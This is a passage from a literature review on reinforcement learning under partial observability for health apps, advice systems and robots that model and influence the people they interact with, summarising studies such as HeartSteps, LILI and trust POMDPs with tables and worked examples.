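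A policy then has to use the particles. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of feeding them to a neural network against a window of stacked observations. It used eight simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot has to catch a target it can rarely see. The table shows success rates for policies that learned only from rewards, except for Beacon Sweep, where it shows the share of five beacons that the agent reached.

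| Task | Best use of particles | Mean and spread of particles only | Stacked observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Ant Tag | 87% | 55% | 2% |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 59% | 32% | 0% |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Odd–Even | 57% | 31% | 26% |
| Beacon Sweep | 98% | 22% | 24% |
| Faint Beacon | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| Diffuse Beacon | 30% | 13% | 14% |

The middle column shows what is lost by reducing a belief to an average. In Hideout Ant Tag, the target may be in either of two places on opposite sides of the centre, so its average position is the centre, where it never is. The same problem arises with people if half the users who send a certain pattern of replies trust the agent completely and the other half don't trust it at all.

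The comparison favours particles in several ways. The filter used the simulator's own rules, and no designer has equivalent rules for people. In the beacon tasks, the particles described the full pattern of signals from the first step, while the window started empty. The Ant Tag agents with windows saw only the last eight observations out of 300 or 400. In Beacon Sweep, a handwritten rule that used only the latest observation reached all the beacons in every test, so the window contained enough information but the learning algorithm failed to use it. The study also didn't test recurrent networks or transformers on the history, which are more natural alternatives to particles than a window is.

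Even a good belief doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Odd–Even, the agent has to name a hidden number, and its belief was exact. Naming the most probable number would have been right 88% of the time, but the best policy in the table was right 57% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues first trained the networks to extract the probabilities from the belief, success rose to 87%. Similar pretraining raised the best result to 88% in Faint Beacon and 92% in Diffuse Beacon, but in both, the networks learned from labels that only the simulator could provide.

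### Training with the state visible

A simulator gives access to the hidden state, so an agent can use that state during training and do without it afterwards. In one version, only the critics receive the state, as in López and Cruz's experiments with delays. In another, the agent learns to imitate an expert that has access to the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) cites proofs that access to the hidden state during training makes the amount of data needed manageable, even for POMDPs in general.

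Van Zuijlen and Antunes compared four ways of learning a policy that acts on the current observation alone, using a randomly generated POMDP with five states, observations and actions. The method whose training data included the states found the best policy. It could estimate how good an action is in each state separately from how likely each state is given the observation, while the other methods had to estimate both together.

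The simulator for an agent that influences people has to include simulated people, whose trust or fatigue follows rules the designer wrote. If the simulator used the engagement model in the earlier example, training with the state visible would quickly produce a policy of sending constant messages. Imitation also has the same weakness as QMDP. An expert that sees the user's condition never needs to ask about it, so an agent that copies the expert doesn't learn to ask.

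### Giving up memory to save computation

Memoryless policies discard the most information but are much easier to compute. The method of van Zuijlen and Antunes improves the rule for one time step, updates its calculations and moves to the next step, sweeping forwards and then backwards through the episode. It can't safely improve all the steps at once, as it could in an MDP, because changing Monday's rule changes how many users are tired on Tuesday, and therefore what the same observation indicates about a user.

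On a random POMDP with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, this method took 0.7 seconds, while a standard gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same solution. That solution is only locally optimal, and the paper compares only memoryless methods, so it doesn't measure how much reward memory would have added. The method also works for short windows if the designer treats each window as an observation.

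These experiments compare methods on problems that a computer can simulate exactly and repeat millions of times, and none of them involved people. Van Zuijlen and Antunes, for example, gave their learners 5,000 new episodes per round of training, while an app that adapts to one person has only a single episode to learn from.

### A small summary or too little data

Suppose the reminder app makes three decisions a day for 90 days, which gives it 270 steps with each user. A window of three steps has 27 possible contents, so each occurs ten times on average. Even if the app sent a message every time, ten messages would typically leave an error of about 15 percentage points in the estimated answer rate. A window of five steps has 243 possible contents, and most would occur once or never. The longer window leaves out less about the user, but the app would have too little data on each possible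 content to learn how to act on it.

The benefit may also be too small to justify the learning. For the original users, the rule based on replies averages 0.007 more per step than alternating, or about two extra answers in 270 steps. An app that sent constantly for 21 of those steps, only to learn that this works badly, would lose the same amount. For the users whose condition changes slowly, the rule produces about 21 extra answers, so an app could experiment far more before losing the benefit.

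A designer can simplify the problem by estimating one set of probabilities from all users together and keeping a separate belief about each user's condition. The app then estimates four numbers from thousands of people and uses each person's replies only to infer that person's condition. This assumes that everyone tires and recovers alike. If some users recover quickly and others slowly, the designer can add the user's type to the hidden state, and the app can infer it from replies. But if a user fits neither type, the app will still assign them to one, and more replies may only raise the probability it gives that type.

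## What have health and advice systems gained or lost by simplifying?

A health app has to learn from very little data. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) describes typical trials as lasting several weeks to a year, with tens to low hundreds of participants and fewer than ten decisions a day. Most apps that learn during a trial therefore use bandits rather than agents that plan ahead. Researchers have mostly used simulated people to test what systems lose through this and other simplifications. Some of the losses they report come from the learning method rather than the simpler model.

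### A walking app with hidden habituation

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) simulates an app that encourages people to walk. Up to 50 times per user, the app chooses between sending nothing, a general message, a message for a stressed user or a message for an unstressed one. The context is whether the user is stressed, and it changes at random.

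The simulated user has two more variables, both between 0 and 1. Habituation h rises by 0.05 with each message and shrinks by 10% whenever the app sends nothing. Disengagement risk rises by 0.4 when a tailored message doesn't match the context, and shrinks by 10% after any other message. If the risk reaches 1, the user quits. A matching message adds 200(1 − h) steps to the user's walking, a general one adds 50(1 − h), and a mismatched one adds none.

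Karine and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if high total rewards followed them. The DQN earned about 3,000 extra steps per user when given the true context and both other variables, but about 1,500 when given only the context and whether the decision number was odd or even. REINFORCE lost only a little with the same restriction. As explained earlier, Q-learning undervalues waiting when the user's recovery doesn't show in the next observation. REINFORCE learns from the rewards of whole episodes, so the benefits of recovery still count.

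The halved return is a poor measure of the value of observing habituation. The simulator's equations give the following totals for two simple rules that always match the message to the true context.

| Rule | Habituation starts at 0 | Habituation starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Send at every decision | 1,900 | 1,530 |
| Send at every second decision | 3,335 | 3,150 |

An agent that knows the context and whether the decision number is odd or even can follow the second rule, which earns at least as much as the DQN did when it could see everything. The DQN therefore had enough information for a good policy but failed to find one. Its return of 1,500 is close to what an agent earns by always sending.

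Both hidden variables can also be calculated when the context is known, because habituation depends only on past messages, and disengagement risk only on past messages and contexts. As with the dose variable described earlier, a designer who knew the equations could add both to the observed state and keep an MDP. The experiment thus shows how much Q-learning loses when its state is too small, which isn't the same as how much is lost by choosing an MDP over a POMDP.

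The comparison between the learners is also uneven. REINFORCE trained on 15,000 episodes and the DQN on 1,000, with three random seeds each, and neither had memory. Karine and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds for methods that learn from realistic amounts of data. They suggest that recurrent networks might remedy the DQN's weaker performance. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) tested such networks on simulated cancer patients. Learners with memory did much better than memoryless ones when observations were noisy and incomplete, but only slightly better when the full state was visible. The hidden state in those simulations is physical, so the result may not carry over to habituation.

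### A probability or a best guess

Real apps have to infer stress from sensors. Karine and colleagues note that current apps routinely act on the most likely context and discard the uncertainty. They compared this with giving the learner the probability of each context. In both cases, the learner could still observe habituation and disengagement risk. The table shows how many more steps per user the learners gained when they had the probabilities.

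| Share of best guesses that are wrong | Gain for the DQN | Gain for REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 | −26 |

The differences in the last row are within the noise. At that error rate, the probabilities are usually close to one half, so they add little to the guess.

The probability helps because three mismatched messages in quick succession make the user quit. When REINFORCE had the probabilities, it often sent nothing if the context was uncertain. With only the best guess, it sent more tailored messages in those situations and lost more users. A designer who already has a stress detector can make this improvement easily, since most such detectors compute a probability before they output a guess.

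A follow-up, *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024), added random variation and differences between users. Its main comparison kept habituation and disengagement risk visible and tested a different simplification, ignoring the agent's own part in causing habituation. Learners that planned ahead reached a return of about 3,000, while a bandit that made this simplification reached about 1,500. The bandit used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible estimate of each action's reward from the agent's current belief and picks the action with the highest draw. The learners had 1,500 simulated users in each trial, however, and Karine and Marlin (2025) report that bandits tend to do better than full reinforcement learning when data are scarce.

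### When should an assistant give advice?

*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) uses a POMDP to decide when an assistant should offer advice. The advice is always correct, but the user follows it only with probability θ, which represents the user's hidden engagement. Without help, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant sees how familiar the situation is and whether the user's decision was correct, but not θ.

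If the user would have been right anyway, advice is redundant and engagement falls:

θ′ = 0.7θ

If the user would have been wrong, engagement rises:

θ′ = θ + 0.3(1 − θ)

A mistake made without advice also raises engagement, and a correct decision without advice leaves it unchanged.

In one simulated run of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with the POMDP policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In a wider set of simulations with the same user settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%. When Steyvers and Mayer changed the settings, the POMDP policy's advantage over constant advice ranged from zero to about six percentage points. It was zero when users were right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the POMDP policy then gave constant advice too.

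These comparisons don't isolate the value of inferring engagement, because the policy mostly gives advice in unfamiliar situations, and the assistant can see whether a situation is unfamiliar. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that ignores engagement and advises whenever the situation is unfamiliar. Under this rule, each piece of advice raises engagement with probability 0.7 and lowers it with probability 0.3, and nothing changes in familiar situations. Engagement therefore averages 0.7 in the long run. Users are right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 in unfamiliar situations and always right in familiar ones, for an average of 89.5%.

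If the assistant has to decide before it sees the current situation, it can use the previous one, since situations change only 10% of the time. This rule averages 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for the POMDP, so it achieves almost all of the gain over constant advice without needing a belief about the user. Inference might help more in a model where the assistant couldn't see familiarity, or where users differed in how quickly they lost interest.

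Steyvers and Mayer had no human data, so it is unknown whether engagement follows these equations. They assume, among other things, that people can tell when advice was redundant, which requires people to know what they would have decided without it.

### A test with people

Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, in *Balancing the Mental Load* (2026), tested an agent that used a POMDP on 120 people. Participants had to remember a sequence of wires in a simulated bomb-disposal task, and the agent chose how many wires to give them in each of 12 trials. The hidden state was the number of wires the person could currently remember, from 3 to 10. The agent's reward was 100 for matching this number, −50 for exceeding it and −10 for falling below it.

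One group had an agent with a POMDP model based on psychological research, a second had the same model adjusted to data from earlier participants, and a third had a standard rule that adds a wire after each correct answer and removes one after two failures in a row. Both POMDP groups gave significantly more correct answers than the third, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly.

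The POMDP agents started worse than the standard rule. According to the fitted regression, participants with the research-based agent answered about 41% of first trials correctly, compared with 75% under the standard rule. By the last trial, they answered about 83% correctly, compared with 34% under the standard rule. The adjusted model did no better than the original. Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that it may have overfit or that the original was already broad enough.

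This is better evidence than a simulation, but the agents differed in more than inference. The POMDP's designers had built in a forecast that capacity would probably rise during the first five trials, fall at the sixth because of stress and fall again from the ninth because of fatigue. The experimenters introduced time pressure halfway through, roughly as forecast. The standard rule had no such forecast and kept adding wires until people failed. A fixed schedule based on the same forecast might have achieved part of the improvement, but the study didn't include one.

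### HeartSteps and the dose variable

HeartSteps shows how an app can plan for habituation without inferring it. In the first study, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3. The suggestions had less effect the longer people were in the study.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning algorithm designed for a second trial, which followed people with mildly high blood pressure for 90 days. The algorithm's state includes the dose variable introduced earlier, with λ = 0.95. The dose counts any suggestion since the last decision, including reminders to stop sitting. With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in 2.7 days. Liao and colleagues chose this value after finding in the first study's data that suggestions had weaker effects when the recent dose was high.

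The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would increase walking over the next 30 minutes, given the dose, the user's location and a few other features. It then subtracts a cost η(D) for the later effects of a higher dose D. The probability of sending is

P(immediate benefit > η(D)), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

The probability reflects the algorithm's uncertainty about the benefit. The limits ensure that it keeps experimenting and that researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

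The penalty η(D) is calculated from a small MDP that treats location, weather and other circumstances as independent random draws at each decision, so a suggestion can affect the future only through the dose. This assumption is false, since a walk now may well affect what the user does next. But it lets the algorithm avoid learning how suggestions change everything else about the user, which would take far more data than one person provides. With η(D) set to zero, the algorithm is an ordinary bandit.

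In simulations based on the first study, the algorithm got more reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 users. But the algorithm also used a different regression, which protects the estimated benefit from errors in predicting how much people would walk anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the dose.

A pilot of the second trial had data from eight people. Seven walked more after the decision times than in their first week, before the suggestions began. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour, but there was no control group. Two cases are more informative about the dose variable. One participant did not respond to suggestions at all, but the algorithm kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another responded strongly until about 10 July and then less and less, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer suggestions until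 about 16 July.

A dose variable, like the message counter discussed earlier, measures what the app has done rather than how the person has reacted. Liao and colleagues proposed adding better measures of burden and engagement.

Dose variables have nevertheless remained common. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a HeartSteps trial with 91 users in which the algorithm still included one. *reBandit* (2024) presents an algorithm for reducing cannabis use and tests it on simulated users whose habituation depends on the last six decisions. In some of these tests, only half the users become habituated, and an algorithm cannot detect that difference from a dose variable alone. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) criticizes deployed bandits for having no explicit model of how people change, and proposes a single engagement state that varies over time.

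Some losses come from ignoring observable data rather than hidden states. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 69 people who had used a toothbrushing app for 70 days. The app sent prompts at the brushing times users had reported at the start. In 47.6% of the half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. An electronic toothbrush recorded the actual times, so the app could have updated its schedule without inferring motivation or fatigue. Gullapalli and colleagues found that adaptive timing brought prompts closer to the next brushing session, and they are now testing it in a randomized trial.

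### Assuming that an intervention wears off at once

Another way to keep the model small is to assume that an intervention changes the person for one step only. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks such as physical therapy, which take long effort before they bring benefits. It models the patient as an agent with their own MDP. A patient who discounts the future heavily or finds the exercises unpleasant may skip them. The app can temporarily raise the patient's discount factor, for example by having them imagine their recovery, or make the exercises feel less burdensome.

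The patient's progress lasts even though the intervention doesn't. Suppose that recovery is worth 10 to the patient, each session costs 1 and brings recovery one step closer, and giving up is worth nothing. A patient who is n sessions away and has a discount factor of 0.5 values continuing at

10 × 0.5ⁿ − (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/(1 − 0.5) = 12 × 0.5ⁿ − 2

This is −0.5 when the patient is three sessions away and +1 at two, so without help the patient gives up at three but continues from two. An app can therefore stop helping once the patient is two sessions away.

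The app observes the patient's progress and last action. It has to learn the patient's discount factor and other characteristics, but these are fixed except when an intervention briefly changes them. Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person equivalent if they lead to the same best policy for the app, even if they predict different behaviour. This is a useful standard for simplification because a model can be quite wrong about the person and still lead to the best policy. They prove such equivalences for some more complex simulated people and report good results with others.

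The assumption that every intervention wears off completely would fail for the users in the HeartSteps studies, whose response weakened over time. If imagining recovery works less well each time, the app should save the exercise for when the patient most needs it. In a model that makes this assumption, saving the exercise has no benefit.

### Building a state from a causal diagram

Designers can ask experts to draw a causal diagram of how messages affect people and use it to decide what the app should remember, instead of relying on a single dose variable. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for ADAPT, a trial of 150 heart patients that is planned to start in autumn 2026. About half of the patients will use an app that learns over 36 weeks. The app can suggest activity twice a day from Monday to Saturday.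 Its goal is to improve how patients feel about being active, which a questionnaire measures once a week, so twelve decisions share each reward.

In the diagram, a suggestion can help by making patients more active and leading them to expect to enjoy activity. It can also do harm by making the app seem less useful, which lowers engagement and affects patients' feelings a week later. The diagram assumes that earlier weeks affect later ones only through two weekly variables, the patient's feelings about activity and how useful they find the app. The state can then leave out most of the history. It keeps the current circumstances, estimates of these two variables, and weighted averages of recent measurements such as step counts and app use.

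Both weekly variables are partly hidden, but the app treats them differently. It uses a particle filter to maintain a belief about the patient's feelings about activity, and includes the mean and spread of that belief in the state. It keeps only a single estimate of the app's perceived usefulness. Liu, Cho and colleagues explain that data on usefulness are weaker and sparser, so learning a full distribution for each patient would add too much error early in the trial.

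The researchers tested the design on simulated patients based on 28 participants in an earlier study. The standard version of the algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. A version that also learned to divide each week's reward among the twelve decisions beat random sending, but only slightly unless the simulated suggestions had strong effects. A well-chosen state was not enough, because the app still had no way to determine which suggestions had helped. The simulated patients also followed the same diagram as the algorithm, so the test can't show whether the diagram is right.

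### Asking the person

An app can also measure the hidden state, typically with a short survey. Surveys burden users, so the app has to decide when one is worth sending. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues call this problem an actively observable MDP. Despite its name, it is a special kind of POMDP with mixed observability.

At each step, the app sees the observed state z and some indirect evidence about the hidden state u, then chooses whether to ask. If it asks, it learns u exactly. Either way, it then chooses its ordinary action, such as whether to send a suggestion. Asking has no immediate penalty, but it can change the next state, for example by making the user less engaged.

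Let b be the app's belief about u. V₁(u) is the best expected return when the app has just asked and learned u. V₀(u) is the return if it knew u without having asked, and V₀(b) is the return if it has to act on its belief. The advantage of asking is

[Σᵤ b(u)V₀(u) − V₀(b)] + Σᵤ b(u)[V₁(u) − V₀(u)]

The first part is the value of the information, which is never negative and is zero if the same action is best whatever the answer. The second part is the later effect of having asked, which is negative if surveys are a burden.

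The reminder app example roughly shows when it helps to ask users about their condition. As calculated earlier, if the app will see the user's condition from the next step on, sending instead of waiting gains 0.267 answers in the long run with a receptive user and loses 0.167 with a fatigued one. Let b be the probability that the user is receptive. Knowing the user's condition before choosing then adds the smaller of 0.267b and 0.167(1 − b) answers. This gain is at most 0.103, at b = 0.385, and only 0.017 at b = 0.9. If the burden of a question reduces long-run answers by 0.05, the app should ask only when b is between about 0.19 and 0.70.

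Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 42 simulated users based on HeartSteps participants. The hidden state was the user's commitment to being active. Each day, the app could ask about this commitment, send a walking suggestion, or both, but too many questions or suggestions reduced engagement. The algorithm used a particle filter to update its belief about the user's commitment while learning the model's parameters.

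The best strategy depended on how much the surveys burdened users. When surveys had no negative effect, asking every day did best, with the selective algorithm close behind. When the effect was very small, the selective algorithm clearly did best, provided that the user's commitment made enough difference to whether a suggestion helped. When the effect was somewhat larger, never asking did best over the period tested, because the selective algorithm had to send surveys to estimate their harm. The selective algorithm's rewards were growing faster by the end, so it might have caught up in a longer trial. Never asking did much worse when the app also had no indirect evidence of commitment, such as unprompted exercise.

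These results assume that a survey reveals the truth. A less demanding option is to let people describe their condition in their own words. Karine and Marlin (2025) added a hidden variable to their walking simulator for whether the user can walk at all that day. Simulated users reported problems such as a twisted ankle. A language model read the latest report and could block a message the bandit had chosen. The bandit still used a small observed state.

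Blocking messages helped a lot when users were unable to walk on at least a quarter of days, but made little difference when they were unable to walk on fewer than a tenth. In the setting that Karine and Marlin examined most closely, no users with the unaided bandit stayed for the full 50 days when unwanted messages strongly increased the risk of quitting.

Part of the improvement came simply from sending fewer messages. The bandit ignored habituation and sent too many, so blocking some of them helped regardless of the user's condition. The system earned higher rewards when users were more often unable to walk, because the blocked messages gave them time to recover from habituation. The most accurate language model judged 99.9% of the reports correctly but led to lower rewards than less accurate ones. Karine and Marlin suggest that the same effect may explain this, since the less accurate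 models mistakenly blocked more messages.

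## How do robots that influence people represent what they cannot see?

A robot that shares a road or a workbench with a person can see their movements many times a second, whereas a health app learns about its user from a few replies a day. The robot therefore observes much of the state directly, but it cannot see how the person decides what to do next, which changes as they get used to the robot. Researchers have represented this hidden decision process in different ways, from a single estimate that the robot treats as true to a belief about how the person will change over dozens of encounters.

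### Influence that fades

Many planning methods for robots assume that a person always responds to the same action in the same way. One treats each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which the robot moves first and the person then picks their best response. If the robot knows the person's reward function, it can predict the response to each of its plans and choose the plan with the best result for itself. This model includes no hidden information about the person and assumes that one encounter does not affect the next.

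Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long this method works on people. They programmed a simulated car to slow human drivers down without hitting them. Online, 45 people chose whether to yield to the car or pass it, and another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants passed the car significantly more often at the last encounter than at the first, and the drivers got significantly further along the road. The drivers had practised without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving probably doesn't fully explain their change.

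At the roundabout, the online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so the car had little influence to lose. In all three settings, participants earned points for the progress the car was trying to prevent, so they had a reason to find a way around it. The study doesn't show whether influence also fades when the person and the robot have the same goal.

### The person's understanding as a known state

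A designer can model a person's changing beliefs and still use an MDP by estimating those beliefs and treating the estimate as part of the observed state. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) does this for people steering an unfamiliar robot arm. The state (x, θ) combines the arm's position, x, with the person's internal model of the arm, θ, such as how strongly it responds and whether it drifts to one side. The arm carries out the average of the person's command and the robot's own. θ changes as the person watches the arm move, so the robot can use its commands to teach them.

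Tian and colleagues recorded 12 people learning to steer the arm without help, then trained a transformer to estimate θ from the arm's movements and the person's commands. Nobody can observe θ, so the recordings didn't include its true values. The researchers instead assumed that people steer almost optimally given what they believe, and looked for the estimates that made the recorded commands most likely. This is normally too slow to compute, because every new value of θ implies a new optimal way of steering. They therefore approximated the arm's motion with linear equations and the person's goal with a quadratic cost, which gives a formula for the person's behaviour. The robot then learns its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated data, with a reward that penalizes errors in θ and large corrections to the person's commands.

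Because the transformer takes in the person's commands, its estimate can reflect how quickly that person is learning. But the estimate is a single value with no measure of uncertainty, so the robot has no reason to test what the person has understood. Tian and colleagues also point out that the model describes an average learner, although people may learn differently.

In the user study, 10 other people used hand gestures to move the arm between four goals. Each person tried an arm that taught them and one that didn't, and the drift was in a different direction each time. The teaching arm exaggerated its drift at first, and people's commands were significantly closer to optimal with it. The participants didn't feel that they had performed better or understood the arm better, perhaps because the sessions were short.

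This study compared teaching with no teaching. The comparison between a robot that models learning and one that assumes people do not change used only simulated people. In one task, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one had enough room. The robot with the fixed model never pushed hard enough to change the person's mind, and after repeated conflict it carried out their commands. The robot that modelled learning intervened more at first, needed to help less later and had a lower total task cost.

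### A strategy that changes between encounters

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, assume that a person has a hidden strategy z, which stays fixed during an interaction and may change before the next one. The next strategy has the distribution

f(z′ | z, τ)

where τ is everything the robot observed, did and earned during the last interaction. For example, a driver who slows down behind a robot car today may overtake it tomorrow if it braked for no apparent reason.

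This problem is a POMDP, but Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI) handles it much like an MDP. A neural network compresses the last interaction into eight numbers that represent the person's next strategy. A second network has to predict the movements and rewards of the next interaction from these numbers, so nobody needs to label the strategies. The robot then uses SAC to choose actions based on its own state and the eight numbers, as if they were the true strategy. The agent state is a compressed window of exactly one interaction. Because SAC maximizes reward over many interactions, the robot can give up some reward now to bring about a better strategy later.

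Xie and colleagues tested LILI on a robot arm that blocked air hockey shots from another robot, which aimed away from the spot where its last shot was blocked. SAC without the strategy estimate learned to cover one side and blocked 44% of shots, while LILI blocked 91%. The arm also earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left. LILI drew 41% of shots to the left, while shots against a version that considered only the current interaction were evenly spread. Planning to influence the opponent raised the average reward from 1.0 to 1.15, a much smaller gain than predicting its strategy gave. In three of the four simulated tasks, all of the other agent's strategies were equally good for the robot, so the version without long-term planning did just as well.

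A more general model can also do worse. Xie and colleagues compared LILI with SLAC, a learning method for POMDPs that doesn't assume the hidden strategy stays fixed during an interaction. In a simple driving task, the other car blocked whichever lane the robot had last used. SLAC repeatedly chose the same lane and failed to pass, while SAC, which had no model of the other driver, got through about half the time by choosing lanes at random.

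The only human opponent was one expert, who took 40 shots against each of two robots. SAC blocked 18 shots and the version of LILI that did not plan to influence its opponent blocked 29. The researchers had intended to test full LILI on people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when people shot imprecisely. The test is therefore evidence for predicting a person's strategy, but not for planning to change it.

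LILI also becomes less effective when the other agent has a longer memory. In one simulation, a target moved according to where the robot had ended most of the last N interactions, and the network received all N interactions as input.

| Interactions that affect the target's next move | Average reward for LILI |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 11 | −4.49 |

SAC scored −5.16 without any model of the target. By eleven interactions, LILI had lost most of its advantage, even though its input contained all the relevant information.

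### People who follow different rules

LILI learns one rule for how strategies change, so it can't distinguish a person who copies the robot from one who avoids it. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) used a recurrent network that takes in the last four interactions and trained it with several simulated partners. The longer history helps the robot infer which rule its current partner follows, just as past replies can show the reminder app how quickly a user recovers.

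In a test of RILI, 18 people built towers from four blocks. The robot chose how far to push each block towards the person, and it earned more reward if the finished tower had a particular order, which people weren't told. The test compared RILI with SILI, a successor to LILI that also assumes one fixed rule. Over 35 towers, RILI reached higher rewards. SILI often left all the blocks at a similar distance, so people had no cue about which to use first.

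RILI also had a procedure for adapting to new partners, which may explain part of the difference. The experimenters told each participant to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in, so the study mainly tested whether the robot could handle differences between people, rather than changes in one person.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, extended the method with a network that estimates both the partner's next strategy and the rule behind it, with a mean and a spread for each. The policy takes the spread into account, so the robot can choose an action that suits several strategies when the estimates are uncertain. They compared this version with LILI in two user studies.

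In the first, 22 people played tag against a virtual robot that started with no experience. They hid on a circle, and over 15,000 rounds the robot caught them 37% more often with the new method than with LILI. Towards the end, the new method also led people to hide more often in the half of the circle nearest the robot's starting point.

In the second experiment, 11 people chose coloured blocks and the robot tried to match their choices without seeing them. The robot had already trained with simulated people. Each participant played 30 rounds with each method, and the new method matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11. LILI chose the middle block 87% of the time, which is the safest guess for a robot that can't predict the person. LILI did best with people who copied its last choice, because they ended up choosing the middle block too, but the new method did better even with them.

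The robot still struggles with people who follow unfamiliar rules. Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would evade the robot, then programmed simulated partners to follow four of the suggested rules. The robot's performance dropped with these partners and took up to 1,000 interactions to recover, far more than most people would tolerate.

They also derived a limit on how much worse a trained robot might do with new people. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ, the average cost with new people exceeds the average cost with the N training partners by at most

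√[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

KL measures how far the robot's estimates have moved from its initial assumptions about partners. Even if KL is zero, the guarantee's margin is 0.36 for 20 partners at δ = 0.05, and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 1,000 partners. Good results with 20 people therefore give only a weak guarantee for a wider population, even if new people come from the same population and the robot has stopped learning.

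Parekh and Losey assume that the rule itself changes at random. If a robot car kept merging in front of the same driver, their method could learn that the driver had become less willing to yield, but it wouldn't treat the car's merging as the cause. The random-drift recommender described earlier has the same limitation.

### Trust and willingness to adapt

Some earlier robots kept a full belief about one psychological quantity that their designers chose in advance. For example, the table-clearing robot of Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues updates a belief about its partner's trust. Tian and colleagues note that this model treats trust as a linear Gaussian system, in which the next level of trust is a linear function of the current level plus normally distributed noise. The robot uses this belief to plan, so it can choose an object partly for its effect on trust.

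Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with 201 people in simulation and 20 people working with a real robot. The robot handled low-risk objects first to build trust. Maximizing trust did not always lead to the best team performance, so the robot sometimes lowered it by failing on purpose.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks*, treat a partner's willingness to adapt as the hidden state. To illustrate, suppose that half of all partners are adaptable and switch to the robot's way of doing a task with probability 0.7 each time the robot insists on it. The other half switch with probability 0.1. If a partner doesn't switch the first time, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 0.50 to

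0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

After a second refusal it is 0.10, and the robot should probably give way. In this example, insisting both influences the partner and reveals something about them. In experiments with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot led to better teamwork than one that only adapted to its partner, and it kept people's trust.

A model with one named quantity, such as trust, needs far less data than a network that has to learn strategies from scratch, and the designer can compare its estimates with what people report. However, these estimates can be wrong when behaviour has another cause. For example, a partner who steps in because they enjoy the task would look like one who distrusts the robot.

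### Two levels of hidden state

Sagheb and colleagues combine a belief with two levels of change. The state is (s, z, φ), where s is the observed physical state, z is the person's current strategy and φ is the set of rules by which that strategy changes. For example, z might be defensive driving, and φ might include the rule that the driver slows down when the robot merges. If a is the robot's action and u is the person's, the hidden parts change according to

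z′ = g_short(s, a, u, z, φ) and φ′ = g_long(s, a, u, φ)

The robot's action appears in both equations, so a merge can make the driver slow down now and also make them less willing to slow down next month.

The robot sees s and the person's last action but not z or φ, so the problem has mixed observability. The robot keeps a belief over z and φ and raises the probability of values that would explain what the person just did. It chooses actions with POMCPOW, an online planner that simulates possible futures from the current belief. The table compares this framework with the other approaches.

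| Approach | What is hidden | How it changes in the model | What the robot plans with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-learning MDP | Person's understanding of the robot | With what the person sees the robot do | One estimate, treated as true |
| LILI | Strategy | Between interactions, by one rule | One estimate, treated as true |
| Parekh and Losey | Strategy and the rule behind it | The robot affects the strategy, but the rule changes at random | Estimates with their spread |
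| Trust POMDP | Trust | With the robot's successes and failures | Full belief |
| Adaptability POMDP | Willingness to adapt | Stays fixed | Full belief |
| Sagheb and colleagues | Strategy and the rules behind it | The robot affects both | Full belief |

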